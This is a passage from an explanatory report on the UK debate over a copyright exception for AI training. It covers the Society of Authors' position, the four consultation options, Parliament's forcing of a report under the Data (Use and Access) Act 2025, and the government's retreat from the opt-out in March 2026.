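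Newton-Rex said there was no technical obstacle to licensing, and recalled a single deal for 800,000 songs when he worked at Stability AI. That deal was with one supplier, whereas material on the open web has countless owners, many of them impossible to trace. The developers' argument against licensing is therefore stronger for the web as a whole than for books, where publishers and collecting societies already know whom to ask for permission.

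Ali also warned that start-ups would compare the UK with the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, which Ali described as more permissive. For this reason the Startup Coalition preferred the broad exception, option 2. Ali also doubted the opt-out, because British firms would have to keep checking for new reservations while American firms did not have to check any. The threat that companies will train abroad therefore counts against licensing everything, but it gives only limited support to option 3. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright* was more favourable and called the government's proposal "a good start".

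Academic researchers at RAi UK criticised a broad opt-out, but also warned that strict copyright without balanced exceptions would favour large technology and media companies over smaller ones. Scholars at CREATe came closer to the Society's view and recommended keeping consent as the default. They argued that an opt-out would be technically difficult, raise costs and make it harder for new firms to enter the market. *Copyright and AI in the UK opting-in or opting-out?*, a later journal article by Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025), called the government's approach a "missed opportunity".

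CREATe still wanted the law changed. It proposed a clearer research exception that would let anyone copy works for research until a product reached the market, when duties to disclose and license would begin. It also found that money from AI deals did not pass transparently to authors and performers, and proposed a legal right for them to share in what their publishers and producers negotiated. The Society has an interest in that right because neither an opt-out nor a consent requirement determines how a publisher divides the fee.

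### What the Society asked for instead

Ganley told the Lords committee on 4 November 2025 that copyright law should stay as it was, and made five requests. Three reappeared in the Fabian Society article: compulsory disclosure of training materials, auditable records, and labels on AI-generated work. The other two were openness about how AI systems operate and make decisions, and consistent rules across countries.

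Disclosure and records would help a novelist find out whether a company had copied their book. Labels would help readers, who Ganley said were buying AI-generated books without realising it, but would not stop anyone training AI on a novel. Ganley said that authors "are not against AI but they are against their work being stolen", and also wanted compensation for past use, which no opt-out could provide.

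The Society's members disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. In October 2026, the Society withdrew from a charter on the ethical use of generative AI a week after its launch because members objected (*Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*, The Bookseller, 2026).

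## Whether the plan favoured AI developers, and what became of recommendation 24

Many writers had a more basic complaint, that the Action Plan would take something from them and give it to technology companies. The bluntest statement of this was an open letter by the illustrator Simona Ciraolo, which Ganley signed on 12 February 2025 and againstthebox (2025) published as *Objection to the Government's Proposed Copyright Exemption for Generative AI Training*. Ciraolo accused Clifford of adopting the "wish list of generative AI developers", and singled out recommendation 24 as an "indefensible transfer of value" from the industry that produces creative work to the one that wants to extract it. The Society had warned of a similar "value transfer" in its own survey, as quoted by againstthebox.

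The charge could mean that Clifford set out to help developers, that he wanted to give them legal rights at authors' expense, or that his proposal would have moved money from authors to developers. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### What Clifford set out to do

Clifford set out to help AI developers because the government had asked him how AI could raise growth. The letter described him as a "venture capitalist turned government advisor", and that background is a fair reason to read his recommendations carefully. But Ciraolo offered no evidence that AI companies had written any of them, and Clifford said he wanted the creative industries to grow too.

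Recommendation 13 is the best evidence that Clifford did not regard British culture as free material for AI developers. In it, he proposed a copyright-cleared collection of British media that the country could license to AI developers around the world, who would have paid to use it. He suggested the BBC, the British Library, the National Archives and the Natural History Museum as possible partners.

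Recommendation 13 is in tension with recommendation 24, because a developer who can lawfully copy a work for free has little reason to buy a licence. The two are compatible if the collection proposed in recommendation 13 consists mainly of material that is not online, such as a broadcaster's archive. Even so, recommendation 13 would have helped large institutions with archives to sell, but offered nothing to novelists whose books were already in circulation.

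### Who would have gained new rights

The letter's argument was stronger on legal rights, because the government's preferred option would have given commercial developers a new freedom to copy and offered authors disclosure rules in return.

Ciraolo wrote in a letter that AI companies would be free to "scrape everything we upload online". This omitted the exception for works whose owners had reserved their rights, though Ciraolo went on to dismiss that opt-out as unworkable.

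The largest companies might have gained less than the letter implied. In the impact assessment published with its March 2026 report, the UK government wrote that it knew of no frontier model (one of the most capable kind) that had been trained in a British data centre. The exception would have allowed American companies to do in the UK what they were already doing at home. It might have mattered more to small British firms that adapt existing models by training them further. The government thought copyright law might affect such firms more than their large American competitors, but wanted better evidence.

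### What the surveys measured

Authors can lose money to AI when developers train on their books without paying a fee, or when publishers and readers use machine-written text instead of their work. A new copyright exception would directly affect the fees. It would have less effect on competition from machine-written text, because a chatbot trained in California competes with British authors whatever UK law allows.

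The surveys that creators' groups cite are mostly about competition. In January 2024, a year before the Action Plan, the Society surveyed its members and other authors. According to Self-Publishing Advice, a website for independent authors, the survey covered whether they used AI, how it was affecting their livelihoods and what should be done about it. The Society received 787 responses. Among translators, 36% said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said AI had reduced the value of their income. Among illustrators, the figures were 26% and 37%.

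Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge reported similar worries among novelists in *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025). Of the 258 published novelists Collett surveyed, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to in future.

Neither sample was random. A translator who has lost half her clients has more reason to fill in a survey about AI than one who is busy, so we cannot use the figures to estimate what share of British translators have lost work. The respondents may also have been wrong about the cause, because a publisher who stops calling rarely explains why. The surveys do show that a substantial number of professionals believe they have lost work to AI, and that the problem had reached translators and illustrators by early 2024.

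Survey results can also vary widely depending on who is asked and how. The government's impact assessment mentions a report by the Independent Society of Musicians in which 99% of the creators surveyed said their work had been scraped without consent. It also mentions a survey by an artists' collecting society in which only 22% said their work had been used to train AI and 63% were unsure. Most creators probably can't be sure, because developers disclose so little.

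In January 2026 the Society and four other organisations published *Brave New World?*, a report on generative AI and creators' livelihoods. They argued that creative jobs were at serious risk unless the government regulated the development of generative AI, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*. The law firm Wiggin noted that the five bodies together represent more than 80,000 creators and performers.

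All these losses happened without the exception that Clifford wanted. An illustrator who lost a book cover to an image generator in 2023 did so while UK law still required permission for commercial training. Her loss is a good reason to ask whether existing law protects her, but it cannot show how much more she would have lost under option 3.

### Licence fees and the case for growth

Licence fees are a better test of the "value transfer", but the evidence is limited. The government counted about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the content owner had a British parent company. Only four AI companies signed them, all American, so the deals brought money into the UK. If an exception had made such deals unnecessary, the country would have lost some of that income, which supports the Society's case.

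But most of the deals seemed to cover private or restricted material, and an exception would not have forced publishers to open their archives. The government also found it was often unclear whether individual creators received any of the money.

Supporters of wider access to data replied that AI would benefit the whole economy, including creative businesses. The impact assessment cites an OECD estimate that adopting AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth, which the government equated to between £55 billion and £140 billion of extra output in 2030. These estimates do not measure what a copyright exception would add.

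The evidence that copyright was holding AI back is much weaker. British companies produced about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The government thought copyright was probably a barrier to training frontier models in the UK, but said the cost of energy and the availability of computing power might also explain the decline. About a third of British AI start-ups were reportedly considering moving abroad, mainly for better funding and bigger markets. Only around 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. The British AI sector more than doubled its output in 2024 under the law Clifford wanted to change.

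Some firms do depend on outside data. In a survey that Microsoft commissioned, 19% of British firms said they already did some form of text and data mining, and 74% of those called access to external data essential. These figures don't show that the firms needed to use copyright works for free.

The open letter put the creative industries' contribution to the economy at £124 billion. Official statistics for the sector include software, a category that covers AI developers and accounted for £62 billion of the £146 billion total in 2024. Figures like these therefore overstate what writers, artists and musicians have at stake, because they also count technology companies on the other side of the argument.

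For the four options in the consultation, the government described the likely effects in words:

| Option | Rightsholders | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Keep the law | Licensing should grow, at a pace that depends partly on foreign law | A significant constraint on training general-purpose models in the UK |
| 1. Require licences in all cases | Might earn more from licensing | Some might delay releasing models in the UK, or leave the market |
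| 2. Broad exception | Less incentive to invest in new work | The most helpful option, though by an uncertain amount |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Uncertain, and dependent on how many opt out and how well it works | Better than the existing law but less attractive than option 2 |

It did not put a monetary value on any of them. It warned that reserving rights under option 3 would probably have little legal effect if developers kept training abroad. The government could not say whether the exception it had proposed fifteen months earlier would transfer value from creators to AI companies, or how much growth the exception would bring in return.

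### What the consultation found

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through the government's online survey platform, Citizen Space, and the rest by email. According to Hogan Lovells, 88% of Citizen Space respondents supported option 1, which would require licences in all cases, and 3% supported the government's preferred option. InPublishing's *Organisations respond to government report on AI and copyright* put support for stronger copyright laws requiring licences at 81%, and reported that over 90% of respondents wanted developers to disclose their sources of training material.

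The UK government acknowledged in its March 2026 report that most responses came from rightsholders and the creative industries. Many used or adapted template letters. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted ministers as saying that the result "partly reflects" the "large response" from creators. The 88% figure doesn't show what the public thought, but officials had asked the people who would be affected, and very few of the creators among them wanted the opt-out.

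Developers gave option 3 only limited support. Hogan Lovells reported that the technology sector favoured options 2 and 3, but some AI companies and researchers told the government that option 3 would be more restrictive than the rules in other countries. They thought it would not achieve the competitiveness Clifford had asked for.

### How Parliament forced a report

While the consultation was open, Parliament was debating a bill on the use of data, and members of the House of Lords used it to press the government on copyright. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led an attempt to make AI developers disclose the works they used. The Commons repeatedly rejected the peers' amendments, and the Lords sent back new ones.

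They eventually reached a compromise, described in Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), under which the government would publish an economic assessment of all four options and a wider report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026. These duties became sections 135 and 136 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The assessment had to cover the effects on copyright owners, AI developers and AI users, including individuals and small businesses, and the report had to cover transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement.

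The Act gave authors no new rights against AI companies, but it required ministers to show their evidence for a policy they had adopted with very little. They did so, and the evidence did not support a firm choice.

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Ganley in November 2025 and published its own report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, in March 2026. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, later said it was clear that the opt-out "would have been unworkable" and unfair to individual rightsholders.

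### The change of policy in March 2026

The government published its report on the last day the Act allowed. It announced that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", citing the strength of feeling in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence and the pace of change in AI and in other countries' laws. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

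The government had not rejected recommendation 24, and the law firm Osborne Clarke pointed out that all the options remained open. Ministers promised not to change copyright law until they were confident that the reform would serve both the creative industries and the wider economy, and they set no date for deciding. Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works* (2026) called this "anticlimactic" and summed up the policy as more consultation "for an indefinite period".

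The government offered further work instead of legislation on most of what the Society had asked for. It would work with industry and experts on best practice for disclosing training data, explore how to label AI-generated content, and leave the licensing market alone for now. It also proposed removing UK copyright protection for computer-generated works that have no human author. In a plan resembling recommendation 13, it would look for ways to give developers access to valuable datasets, including through the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural works.

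The European Writers' Council's *UK* (2026) congratulated the Society, one of its members, on defending copyright successfully. The Society itself said there were "still huge levels of uncertainty" while AI companies went on using authors' work without permission, and warned that further delay would have a "catastrophic and irreversible impact" on authors. This is consistent with the Coalition's insistence a year earlier that there was no uncertainty in the law, because the Society was now complaining about the government's intentions and the lack of enforcement. But one part of the Society's request, that existing copyright law stay as it was, had been granted, at least for the time being.

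Publishers were already worried about a different exception, for "science and research" or "commercial research". Owen Meredith of the News Media Association said it could be even more harmful and urged ministers to rule it out. The scholars at CREATe had proposed a similar exception, partly because the existing one stops universities from sharing training datasets with each other or with companies. Meredith's fear is understandable, since almost any AI company could describe its early work as research. CREATe's version would still require disclosure and licences once a product reached the market, so its effect on authors would depend on whether anyone enforced those requirements.

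Tom West, chief executive of Publishers' Licensing Services, argued that no new exception was needed because there was "no market failure". His organisation had just launched the first stage of a collective licence for AI at the London Book Fair. The government saw several market failures, including that creators could not find out who had used their work and that small rightsholders had a weak bargaining position. These failures support disclosure and collective licensing more than they support letting developers copy without paying.

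### Events since March 2026

In its May reply to the Lords committee, the government confirmed that it no longer preferred the opt-out. Keeley welcomed this but wanted ministers to rule out a commercial research exception and to require disclosure by large developers, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). She said that best practice alone would not "drive compliance or enable robust enforcement". She also suggested that ministers use the new Sovereign AI Fund, which supports promising AI companies, to insist that those companies respect copyright and disclose more. Ministers could do this without waiting for a new copyright law.

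In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been preparing the copyright policy with the culture department and the Intellectual Property Office. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*).

A public petition by Edward Phelan asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they trained on, in enough detail for creators to identify their own (Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*). It passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the new government to respond. In its reply of 27 August, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade said it was considering what creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. It did not reject a statutory duty,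 but would first complete a review, announced by ministers in March, of how creators can control their work online.

On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons committee that covers culture and media, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the review would appear, what the government was doing to help smaller creators license their work, and whether an interim report on labelling was still due that autumn. A consultation on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness, had been planned for the summer, and she asked when it would start. She requested answers by 30 October, but no reply appears to have been published by early December.
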